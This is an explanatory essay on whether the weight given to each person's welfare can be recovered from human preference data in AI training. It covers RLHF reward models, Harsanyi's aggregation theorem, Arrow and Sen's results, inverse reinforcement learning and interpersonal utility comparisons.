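# Can the weight given to each person's welfare be recovered from human feedback in AI training?

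## What is a welfare weight, and where does AI training need one?

A welfare weight is a number that sets how much one person's gains and losses count in a decision that affects several people. Welfare economics studies such decisions because nearly every public policy helps some people and hurts others. AI training raises the same problem because companies train a system on the judgments of many people who disagree, and the finished system follows one set of rules for all of them. Training therefore has to favor some people's preferences over others'. The question is whether the weights implied by that choice can be recovered from the judgments themselves. Economists have argued since the 1930s over the closely related question of whether any observation could show that one person gains more than another loses.

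### Utilities and weights

Person $i$'s utility function, $u_i$, gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. The numbers represent the person's preferences on a scale specific to that person. Treating them as a measure of welfare also requires assuming that people are better off when they get what they prefer. This assumption can fail, because people sometimes prefer things that are bad for them.

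If only the order of a person's options matters, any utilities in the right order will do, so 3, 2, 0 works as well as 100, 2, 0. The sizes of the gaps matter when we add up several people's utilities, because they affect the total. The gaps are usually measured from choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person can be assigned utilities whose probability-weighted averages predict those choices. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, their utility for B is exactly halfway between their utilities for A and C. The zero point and the size of the unit can still be chosen freely, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

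An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's gain, or level of welfare, is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. A single person's utility function contains no such comparison. Comparing a gain of 3 on one person's scale with a gain of 1 on another's requires a conversion rate between the scales, just as comparing 3 dollars with 1 pound requires an exchange rate.

Take one AI assistant that serves three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and must follow either policy A or policy B (long answers or short ones, say). Ana prefers A, and the other two prefer B. A weighted sum multiplies each person's utility by that person's weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

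$$W(x) = w_{\text{Ana}}\,u_{\text{Ana}}(x) + w_{\text{Ben}}\,u_{\text{Ben}}(x) + w_{\text{Chloe}}\,u_{\text{Chloe}}(x)$$

The assistant follows whichever policy has the larger total.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 3 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total with Ana's weight cut to 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |

With equal weights, A wins by 3 to 2. If Ana's weight is halved, B wins by 2 to 1.5. The winner switches at a weight of 2/3, where the two totals are equal. The last two rows of the table use the same utilities for all three people, so nobody's preferences have changed between them.

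A person's weight is meaningful only relative to the utility scale it multiplies. Utilities of 6 and 0 would describe Ana's preferences as well as 3 and 0 do, and a weight of 1/2 on the new scale would give the same totals as a weight of 1 on the old one. Only the ratios between people's weights matter, because doubling all three weights doubles both totals and doesn't change which option wins.

Ana's weight might be 1/2 for either of two reasons. One of her units may stand for half as much welfare as one of Ben's. Her gain of 3 is then a gain of 1.5 in a unit that everyone shares, and B wins because it produces more total welfare. Or her units may be the same size as Ben's, so that her gain is three times his, but the decision-maker thinks her gains should count for less because she is already far better off. B then wins even though A produces more welfare.

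The combined weight therefore has two factors:

$$w_i = c_i\,p_i$$

The conversion factor $c_i$ turns person $i$'s own units into the shared unit. The priority weight $p_i$ is the ethical weight given to that person's welfare in the shared unit. On the reading where Ana's numbers run large, $c_{\text{Ana}}$ is 1/2 and $p_{\text{Ana}}$ is 1. On the reading where she is already well off, $c_{\text{Ana}}$ is 1 and $p_{\text{Ana}}$ is 1/2. The assistant behaves identically in both cases, but someone who disagrees with its choice would have to argue about the size of Ana's gain in the first case and about fairness in the second.

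A weighted sum is one kind of social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking for the group. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. An equally weighted sum ranks the two responses equally. Multiplying the utilities instead favours the first response (with two people, the products are 4 and 3). For small changes in utility, multiplying works like a weighted sum that gives more weight to people with low utility, so choosing to multiply is also a choice about whose welfare gets priority, even without an explicit list of weights.

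### How an AI system learns from many people's feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known method of fitting a language model to people's judgments. By the time it begins, the model has already learned to continue text and usually to follow instructions. RLHF changes which of its possible answers it tends to give. It is now only one part of this later training, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes as a sequence that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Welfare weights matter mainly in the training that uses people's preferences, because a checkable result is right or wrong whoever asked.

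That part begins with annotators, people whose judgments of model outputs serve as training data. An annotator sees a prompt with two or more responses and marks which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

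The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Most use the Bradley–Terry model for this, which is the assumption that the probability of choosing one output over another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. For a person $i$ who chooses between A and B:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i(A) - u_i(B))}}$$

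The wider the gap in utility, the more reliably the person picks the better option. If the utilities are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. If the three people in the example chose this way, Ana would pick A over B about 95% of the time, while Ben and Chloe would each pick B about 73% of the time.

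To fit the reward model, developers substitute its scores for the utilities in the formula and search for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. The choices therefore can't determine a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers had an average score of 0.

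The example has three utility functions, one for each person, but the usual reward model gives each response a single score. According to Halpern and colleagues, this assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that when two of them disagree, at least one has misjudged a quality that is the same for both. That may be harmless when the question is which of two summaries is more accurate. But if Ana likes long answers and Ben dislikes them, neither has misjudged anything, and the fitting procedure still balances their preferences using weights that nobody specified.

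In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the system generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, omits the separate reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons, but it also ordinarily fits one model to everyone's choices.

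Training produces one policy, a rule that assigns to each prompt a set of probabilities over responses, and the developer deploys it to everyone. The policy can still treat people differently when their prompts differ. Ana, for example, can ask for a long answer. But the defaults are common to all users, and so are the effects on people who never typed a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues considered training models that adapt to particular groups, but noted that even those could affect the wider society. They also thought it impossible to train a system aligned with everyone's preferences at once, or one whose trade-offs everyone would endorse.

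### Why annotators seldom weigh one person against another

Annotators hardly ever have to decide between two people like Ana and Ben. A typical prompt comes from one user with one task, and the annotator judges which response does that task better. The InstructGPT contractors had to infer what the writer of the prompt intended and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. For borderline cases, the guidelines for the final evaluations suggested that contractors ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That question involves one imagined recipient and nobody else who would lose from the choice. Almost half of the prompts asked for some piece of text. Among the prompts that contractors checked for requests for a moral judgment, they marked only about 1% as making one.

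Such a comparison may be good indirect evidence of what the user would prefer, but it contains almost no information about how much that user's gain should count against someone else's loss. The conflict between people arises later, when comparisons by different annotators about different users are used to train the same reward model. This conflict is hard to detect in the data beforehand because, to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Where they measured agreement among the training contractors, it was about 73%.

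Harm to third parties is the main exception. A response can help the user at another person's expense, and the contractors had to judge such cases. But OpenAI's researchers had largely decided in advance how to make that trade-off. While collecting training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and to prefer a more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. The judgments of a contractor who followed these rules reflect OpenAI's trade-off between users and other people, and it would be difficult to recover the contractor's own view from them.

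It is also far from obvious that the people with weights should be the annotators. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone a system will affect, including small children and animals, for whom others would have to speak. The annotators are at best a sample of this population. What their judgments represent depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that annotators may be extending the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about facts such as what a community finds offensive, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Annotators who only extend the designers' judgment have no claim to a separate weight, and the designers may overrule them at will. If annotators represent a population, Coyne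 allows that some groups may need extra weight.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. Either factor of the combined weight could justify this. A choice between two responses doesn't show how much is at stake for the chooser, so extra weight could account for the group's larger stake. Or the group could have a claim to priority even if the stakes are equal. The size of the extra weight would surely depend on which justification is meant, though the suggestion itself is compatible with both.

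More recent work sometimes states the weights explicitly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) presents a method for deciding whose real answers to collect when AI simulators stand in for most people's answers in the training data. The method maximises a social welfare function that includes a priority set by the application. In tests that favoured a designated group and poorly represented individuals, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75 to 86% of the gap in average predictive utility between training on simulated labels alone and training on true ones. "Utility" here means the quality of the labels for a person, which is much easier to put on a common scale than how well that person's life goes. The priority is an input to the method, so the results show that training can use weights someone supplies, but not that it can recover them.

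### Identified, stable, right

Suppose someone proposes 1/2 as Ana's combined weight, given the utilities in the table and weights of 1 for Ben and Chloe. We can ask three separate questions about that number.

A kind of data identifies a quantity if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible value for it. Watching a decision-maker choose B over A does not identify Ana's weight, because every value below 2/3, including 1/2 and 1/10, would produce the same choice. Knowing that her weight is below 2/3 may be enough to predict the next choice between A and B but far too little to predict a choice with different stakes. Even an exact value of $w_{\text{Ana}}$ would not determine how it divides into conversion factor and priority weight.

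The recovered weight should be stable over time and across wordings. If the same respondents' answers imply a weight of 1/2 in May and 1 in June, or 1/2 when a question is about losses and 1 when it is about gains, then the assistant's policy depends on the month or the wording. Each weight might be an accurate measurement, but a developer has to choose one to train on.

Measuring a welfare weight doesn't settle whether it is the right one. Suppose the residents of a town have for decades counted a newcomer's welfare at half their own in every recorded decision. Researchers could estimate that weight from the data to three decimal places, but whether an assistant that serves the town should use it would still be an ethical question, on which newcomers and established residents would presumably disagree.

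## Can each person's own choices show whose gain is larger?

Each person's own choices can't show whose gain is larger. A record of every choice that Ana, Ben and Chloe would make according to their own preferences would be compatible with Ana's gain being either larger or smaller than Ben's. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. It applies even to people who are perfectly consistent and know exactly what they want, so collecting more or cleaner data of this kind doesn't help.

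### Rescaling one person's utilities

Replace Ana's utility function with a new one:

$$u'_{\text{Ana}}(x) = a\,u_{\text{Ana}}(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant keeps her options in the same order, so her choices between certain options stay the same. Her choices between gambles stay the same too. A lottery is a list of options with a probability $p(x)$ for each. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the new expected utility of a lottery is

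$$\sum_x p(x)\,[a\,u_{\text{Ana}}(x) + b] = a\sum_x p(x)\,u_{\text{Ana}}(x) + b$$

This is the old expected utility multiplied by $a$, plus $b$, so whichever of two lotteries had the higher expected utility before still has it now. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also implies that if a person's utilities are changed in any other way, their averages no longer predict that person's choices. Choices between lotteries therefore determine Ana's utilities except for $a$ and $b$.

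The weighted sum does depend on $a$. The difference it assigns to A and B becomes

$$W(A) - W(B) = w_{\text{Ana}}\,a\,[u_{\text{Ana}}(A) - u_{\text{Ana}}(B)] + \text{(the same terms as before for Ben and Chloe)}$$

The constant $b$ doesn't affect the result because it raises both options equally, but a small enough $a$ can reverse the result. In the example, suppose Ana also values a third policy, C (medium-length answers), at 2. The assistant still has to follow A or B, and everyone has a weight of 1.

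| | Ana's original numbers | Ana's numbers halved |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility from A | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ana's utility from C | 2 | 1 |
| Ana's utility from B | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's expected utility from a 2/3 chance of A, otherwise B | 2 | 1 |
| Total for A across the three people | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total for B across the three people | 2 | 2 |

In both columns, Ana prefers A to C and C to B. In both, she is indifferent between C for certain and a 2/3 chance of A, and she takes the gamble if the chance is any higher. She would make the same choices in either column, yet the sum is highest for A in one and for B in the other.

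A gain of 1.5 describes Ana just as well as a gain of 3, because someone had to pick a number for the distance between B and A on her scale and nobody ever observed a 3.

The same thing happens with whole groups. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) consider two groups of equal size choosing between an option and an alternative that has a utility of 0 for everyone. In the favourable group, 90% value the option at 1 and the rest at −1. In the unfavourable group, 30% value it at 1 and 70% at −1. The group averages are 0.8 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4, so the option wins. Multiplying every utility in the unfavourable group by 3 changes nobody's choices, but it lowers that group's average to −1.2, so the option loses by 0.4. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey conclude that choice data can never identify such a difference in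 intensity, and that the scale is up to the analyst.

The Bradley–Terry model connects the size of Ana's gap with how often she picks A, but only relative to the noise in her own choices. If we halve her utilities and her noise together, she picks A exactly as often as before, so the model can't show whether her gain is larger than someone else's.

### What choices between gambles do measure

It may seem odd that gambles fail here, since economists introduced them to measure strength of preference. They do measure it, within one person. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the general rule. Suppose we want to know whether a person gains more by moving from $A$ to $A'$ than by moving from $B$ to $B'$. The two inequalities below are the same inequality with its terms rearranged and halved:

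$$u(A') - u(A) > u(B') - u(B)$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(A') + \tfrac{1}{2}u(B) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(B') + \tfrac{1}{2}u(A)$$

The second line describes a choice we can offer someone between two coin tosses, one between $A'$ and $B$ and the other between $B'$ and $A$. Ana, for instance, would rather have C for certain than toss a coin for A or B, since 2 is more than 1.5. So the step from B to C is worth more to her than the step from C to A. It is worth twice as much, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio, because $a$ multiplies both steps and $b$ cancels out of each.

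Now try to do the same with two people. Ana's gain from having A instead of B exceeds Ben's loss if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{Ana}}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{Ben}}(A) > \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{Ana}}(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{Ben}}(B)$$

The algebra is correct, but neither Ana nor Ben faces this choice. It would be faced by someone with an even chance of becoming Ana or Ben, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi used an imaginary chooser like this in a separate argument for utilitarianism. But the chooser needs a view on how being Ana under A compares with being Ben under B, which is the comparison we hoped to learn from the choices.

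Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that lottery choices give each person a cardinal scale, on which ratios between gaps are meaningful. They don't show whether a gap on one person's scale equals a gap on another's, because the method builds each scale from that person's ranking alone. Economists who agree with Lionel Robbins that comparisons between people are unscientific can therefore use lottery utilities without contradicting themselves.

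### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

If people's choices can't supply the weights, perhaps some reasonable conditions on the group's ranking can. The best-known result of this kind comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns a social observer, a real or imagined person who ranks lotteries on behalf of the group, and it has three premises:

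1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The most important of these is independence. Someone who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with some third lottery.
2. The observer's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same conditions.
3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

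Given these premises, choose any lottery utilities $u_i$ for the people and $W$ for the observer. There are then numbers $w_i$ and $d$ such that

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + d$$

Suppose the observer also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then there are weights that fit and are all positive.

The theorem's proof starts from Pareto indifference, which requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility leave everyone indifferent, so the observer's valuation can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin with any bias decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The observer's valuation averages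 in the same way, so it must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

An observer who multiplies people's utilities, or looks only at the worst-off person, violates at least one of the three premises. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, because every set of positive weights satisfies all three premises. One observer could give Ana a weight of 1/10 and another could give her a weight of 10, and both would satisfy them. The weights describe a ranking that the observer already has, and people's own choices don't determine that ranking. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey make this point against economists who cite Harsanyi when they average utility over a population. Averaging weights each person by their share of the population, but the theorem's weights don't have to be related to those shares.

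Even when we know the observer's whole ranking, the weights depend on how we wrote down everyone's utilities, because

$$w_i\,u_i(x) = \frac{w_i}{a}\,\big(a\,u_i(x)\big)$$

The pairs $(w_i, u_i)$ and $(w_i/a,\; a\,u_i)$ give the same social ranking of every option and every lottery, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a weight of 1/2 for Ana reflects the size of her units or a lower priority. Greaves notes that we can always choose the scales so that the weights disappear and the observer appears to add up everyone's utilities equally, but this equality comes from the choice of scales.

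According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, once we hold the scales fixed, including the observer's own, the weights are unique exactly when the people's utility functions are affinely independent. This means that no one's function equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Equivalently, for each person there must be some pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and the others are indifferent. The observer's attitude to that pair shows how much that person counts.

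The example with Ana, Ben and Chloe fails this test badly. Ben and Chloe have identical utilities over A and B, and Ana never cares about anything that leaves them indifferent. Suppose the observer's utility is higher by 1 for A than for B. The only constraint on the weights is then

$$3w_{\text{Ana}} - w_{\text{Ben}} - w_{\text{Chloe}} = 1$$

The weights (1, 1, 1), (1, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 3, 2) all satisfy it. The condition requires at least four options for three people, and more options for more people.

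The condition is easy to meet with private goods, because throwing away some of Ana's food need not matter to anyone else. It is harder to meet with public goods, which everyone shares, and a single policy for all of an assistant's users is a public good in this sense. Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that with pure public goods, preferences must be sufficiently diverse and no two people may have the same ones. If two users want the same thing from the assistant in every case, their preferences and the observer's ranking can at best determine the sum of their weights, not how that sum is divided between them.

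### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi took his theorem to justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem is about the numbers that predict choices between lotteries, and that those numbers need not measure welfare. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls similarly objected that such numbers merely reflect people's attitudes to gambling.

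Suppose everyone is cautious about risk, so that each person's lottery utility is the square root of their welfare. Compare a policy that gives two people welfare levels of 9 and 1 with a policy that gives both of them 5. A utilitarian is indifferent, since each policy produces a total welfare of 10. But the lottery utilities sum to 4 under the unequal policy (3 + 1) and about 4.47 under the equal one (√5 + √5), so an observer who adds up lottery utilities prefers the equal policy and isn't a utilitarian, despite satisfying all of Harsanyi's premises.

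John Weymark made the objection more precise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are about which lotteries a person prefers, and expected utility is just a convenient way to represent those preferences. If we cubed everyone's utilities, we could still predict every choice by taking cube roots before averaging, but the observer's formula would no longer be a weighted sum of the individual numbers. Weymark concluded that writing the formula as a sum has no ethical significance.

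Greaves defends Harsanyi against the charge that he missed the quantity earlier utilitarians had in mind. She argues that when Bentham or Mill wrote about happiness, the word didn't determine which of several scales measured the gaps between a person's better and worse outcomes. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to choose the scale and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that reading. She regards the dispute as largely about what a word means, and her own answer to that question is tentative.

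Fleurbaey and Mongin reply more formally. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has comparable welfare numbers for everyone and ranks options that involve no risk by the sum of those numbers. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The sum of welfare numbers still represents the utilitarian's ranking of the riskless options, and by the theorem, so does a weighted sum of lottery utilities. In the square-root example these two sums disagree, since one is equal for the equal and unequal policies and the other isn't. Given enough variety in the options, the sums can always give the same ranking only if each person's lottery utility is their welfare number multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So any other observer who satisfies the premises maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

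A critic can still reject the premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair observer might prefer tossing a coin for an indivisible good to giving it outright to either of two people, even if the two outcomes are equally good. An observer who maximises expected utility cannot have that preference. Weymark has also conceded only part of his own case. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he accepts that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the reply inadequate on normative grounds.

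This debate is about whether gambles correctly measure the gaps on one person's scale. Even if Harsanyi is right that they do, recovering welfare weights also requires an exchange rate between Ana's scale and Ben's, which is still missing. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin assume comparable welfare numbers, and even then the observer's weights may be unequal, which they call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. Under their assumption, everyone's welfare is already in a shared unit, so every conversion factor $c_i$ is 1 and the weights in the observer's ranking are priority weights.

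### Which comparisons a rule needs

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen asked which rules for ranking options we can still use if we allow only certain comparisons between people.

We can compare people's gains in welfare or their levels of welfare. Adding up utilities requires comparable gains. Rawls's maximin principle, which prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off, requires comparable levels, so the constant $b$ can change how it ranks the options, though it can't change their ranking by sum. With the original numbers, the worst-off person has 0 under both A and B, so they tie under maximin. If we add 1 to all of Ana's utilities, the worst-off person has 0 under A and 1 under B, so B ranks higher. If we add 1 to Ben's and Chloe's instead, A ranks higher. Neither change affects anyone's choices or how A and B rank by sum.

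Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, set out the main cases for engineers who design systems that many people share. They want a rule that produces a consistent ranking of at least three options whatever utilities people have. They impose three further conditions:

- If everyone is better off under one option than another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
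- Tiny changes in utilities don't make the ranking jump.

The table lists the rules that are not ruled out, with a row added for Arrow's case. Hall and colleagues use costs, which are converted to utilities in the table.

| Information about utilities | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Dictatorship only (Arrow) |
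| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | If the rule treats people alike, ranking by whoever is in a fixed position, such as the worst-off (maximin) |
| Cardinal, no comparison | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | Dictatorship only (Sen) |
| Cardinal, comparable units | $a u_i + b_i$ | Weighted sums |
| Cardinal, full comparability | $a u_i + b$ | Average utility adjusted for how unequally people share it, which includes sums and maximin |

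The top row is based on Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s. Arrow used only each person's ranking of the options. He proved that with three or more options, any rule for combining these rankings that respects unanimous preferences and the independence of irrelevant alternatives is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still applies if we also collect lottery choices, which measure intensity, as long as the scales remain incomparable. By independence, the ranking of A and B can depend on only two numbers per person, which for Ana are 3 and 0. But we can rescale her utilities to turn 3 and 0 into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1 and 0, or 100 and 99. We can do the same for Ben and Chloe, with a different $a$ and $b$ for each person. A rule that gives the same ranking under all these rescalings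 can depend only on who prefers A and who prefers B. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only this information, so it applies here. To measure the intensity of one person's preferences, we have to compare at least two gaps between her utilities, and independence restricts the rule to one gap at a time.

Lottery choices are therefore useless to such a rule unless people's units of utility can be compared. Once they can, weighted sums are possible, but the weights are still undetermined. Hall and colleagues obtain equal weights by adding anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's utilities never changes the ranking. Anonymity is an ethical requirement of equal treatment, and the weights it sets are priority weights.

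Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and compares levels can't consistently refuse to compare gains, which is why the table has no row for cardinal utilities with comparable levels alone. Suppose Ana in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and they also match in a second pair of situations at a different level. Then Ana's gain between her two situations equals Ben's gain between his. If their utilities are cardinal, this equality gives the exchange rate for all their other gains.

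The other way out is to relax independence. Hall and colleagues describe a rule that also uses one fixed fallback, which is worse for everyone than any other option. The rule picks the option with the largest product of people's gains over the fallback, an idea that John Nash introduced for bargaining. Suppose the fallback gives Ana −2 and the other two −1 each. Their gains are then 5, 1 and 1 under A, with a product of 5, and 2, 2 and 2 under B, with a product of 8. Halving all of Ana's utilities, including the one for the fallback, halves both products, so B still wins and no one has to compare Ana's units with Ben's.

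However, the result now depends heavily on the benchmark, as it otherwise would on the weights. If the fallback were only slightly bad for Ana, at −0.5, the products would be 3.5 for A and 2 for B, and A would win. The rule also allows an exponent on each person's gain. This exponent acts as a weight, and people's choices don't determine it either. Rules that fix a common scale from each person's best and worst options similarly give up independence.

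### The same gap in inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face a version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who try to recover preferences from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for the best way to pursue it. The defining difficulty for economists is identification, and inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty in a setting with sequential decisions and a reward at each step.

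Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of zero everywhere "explains" anything the agent does, because all behaviour is then equally good. We can rule that out by assuming that the agent strictly prefers what it chose. But if $R$ explains the behaviour, so does $aR + b$ for any positive $a$. Over an endless sequence of steps, the total becomes $a$ times the old total plus the constant $b/(1-\gamma)$, and the same behaviour is best. (If the agent can end the sequence early, adding $b$ may change its behaviour, since a positive $b$ makes it worth carrying on.)

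Sequences also create an ambiguity that single choices don't have. Assign any bounded number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ the agent can be in, and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for moving from one state to the next. When we add up these extra terms, each state's number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the one for the starting state:

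$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change where it starts, so its best behaviour is the same. If Ana writes a draft and then finishes a report, and rewards aren't discounted, rewards of 0 for the draft and 3 for the finished report predict the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 1. Her behaviour doesn't show whether she enjoys drafting or only does it to finish the report.

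Watching Ana in more environments, especially ones that involve chance, would remove some of these ambiguities. It wouldn't determine the factor $a$, for the same reason that lotteries don't. That doesn't matter to a developer who wants a system to act as Ana would, because every value of $a$ leads to the same behaviour. But a developer who infers separate reward functions for Ana and Ben, and trains one assistant on their sum, has to choose an $a$ for each of them, and the assistant's behaviour will depend on the choice.

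## What besides choice could justify comparing people's welfare?

People compare the welfare of others every day, usually without trouble and without asking anyone to choose between lotteries. For example, a parent who can give only one child the front seat gives it to the one who gets carsick. Each person's choices don't determine how to convert between their welfare scale and someone else's, so these comparisons must have another basis, if they have one. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that the basis was ethical and that economists had been presenting it as science.

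### Robbins's challenge

Robbins objected to a popular argument for redistribution, which says that because an extra dollar means less to a person the more dollars they already have, moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one should raise total satisfaction. That conclusion requires a comparison between two people, but the premise only compares the same person with more money and with less. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins wrote that neither of two people can measure by introspection what goes on in the other's mind, and concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

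Robbins didn't think that politicians should therefore ignore the poor. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he said their disagreement had very slight practical implications. He recalled a story in which an official in India explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no observation that would prove him wrong. In politics, Robbins preferred to count each person as one and treat people as if they were equally capable of satisfaction. This sets everyone's conversion factors by decision, and a developer who did the same for Ana and Ben couldn't claim to have measured those factors.

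### Evidence about other minds

The British economist Ian Little replied in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950) that comparisons of satisfaction are ordinary judgments of fact. We never observe another person's feelings directly, but we are justified in believing that a man who has just shut his hand in a car door is in pain. We rely on his face, his words, what he does next and the fact that his nerves are much like ours. The same evidence suggests that he is worse off than someone who has bumped an elbow. A sceptic who rejects this evidence for comparing the two people has to explain why it is enough to show that either of them feels anything.

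This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that other minds are inaccessible, but it is less clear that it gives us a conversion factor. List (2002) asks in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* what would follow if we had far better evidence than we do. We would know all of each person's choices. We could also observe some quantity that rises whenever the person's gain rises, such as a facial expression or a pattern of neural activity, and measure it on the same scale for everyone.

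Suppose Ana gains 2 on her scale when she gets C instead of B, Ben gains 1 on his when he gets B instead of A, and a brain scanner gives the same reading for both gains. If equal readings mean equal gains in welfare, two of Ana's units are worth one of Ben's. Her conversion factor is then 1/2 if his is 1, and B wins (assuming Chloe is like Ben). But Ana's brain may respond only half as strongly as Ben's to the same change in welfare. Then the matching readings mean she gained twice as much as he did, so her conversion factor is 1 and A wins. Both hypotheses fit all the choices and readings.

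So even unlimited data of this kind would identify the conversion factors only if we also assume that welfare shows up in the same way in everyone. List describes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because welfare is a certain physical state or always accompanies one. A pragmatist adopts it as good scientific method, and a sceptic rejects it.

Harsanyi justified comparing people's welfare with his similarity postulate, the assumption that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we allow for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. He wrote in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every respect we can observe, it is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis" that they differ in some hidden way. The philosopher Donald Davidson stated the sceptic's answer, that there is "no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

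Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument when two people are alike in every observable respect. But Ana and Ben aren't, and the postulate doesn't specify how much to allow for their differences. If Ana's face barely moves when she gets what she wants, she may feel little, or her family may have frowned on displays of feeling. Evidence about her family could help us decide which, but gathering it would take considerable research for just one person, and we would still be using other people's expressions as the standard.

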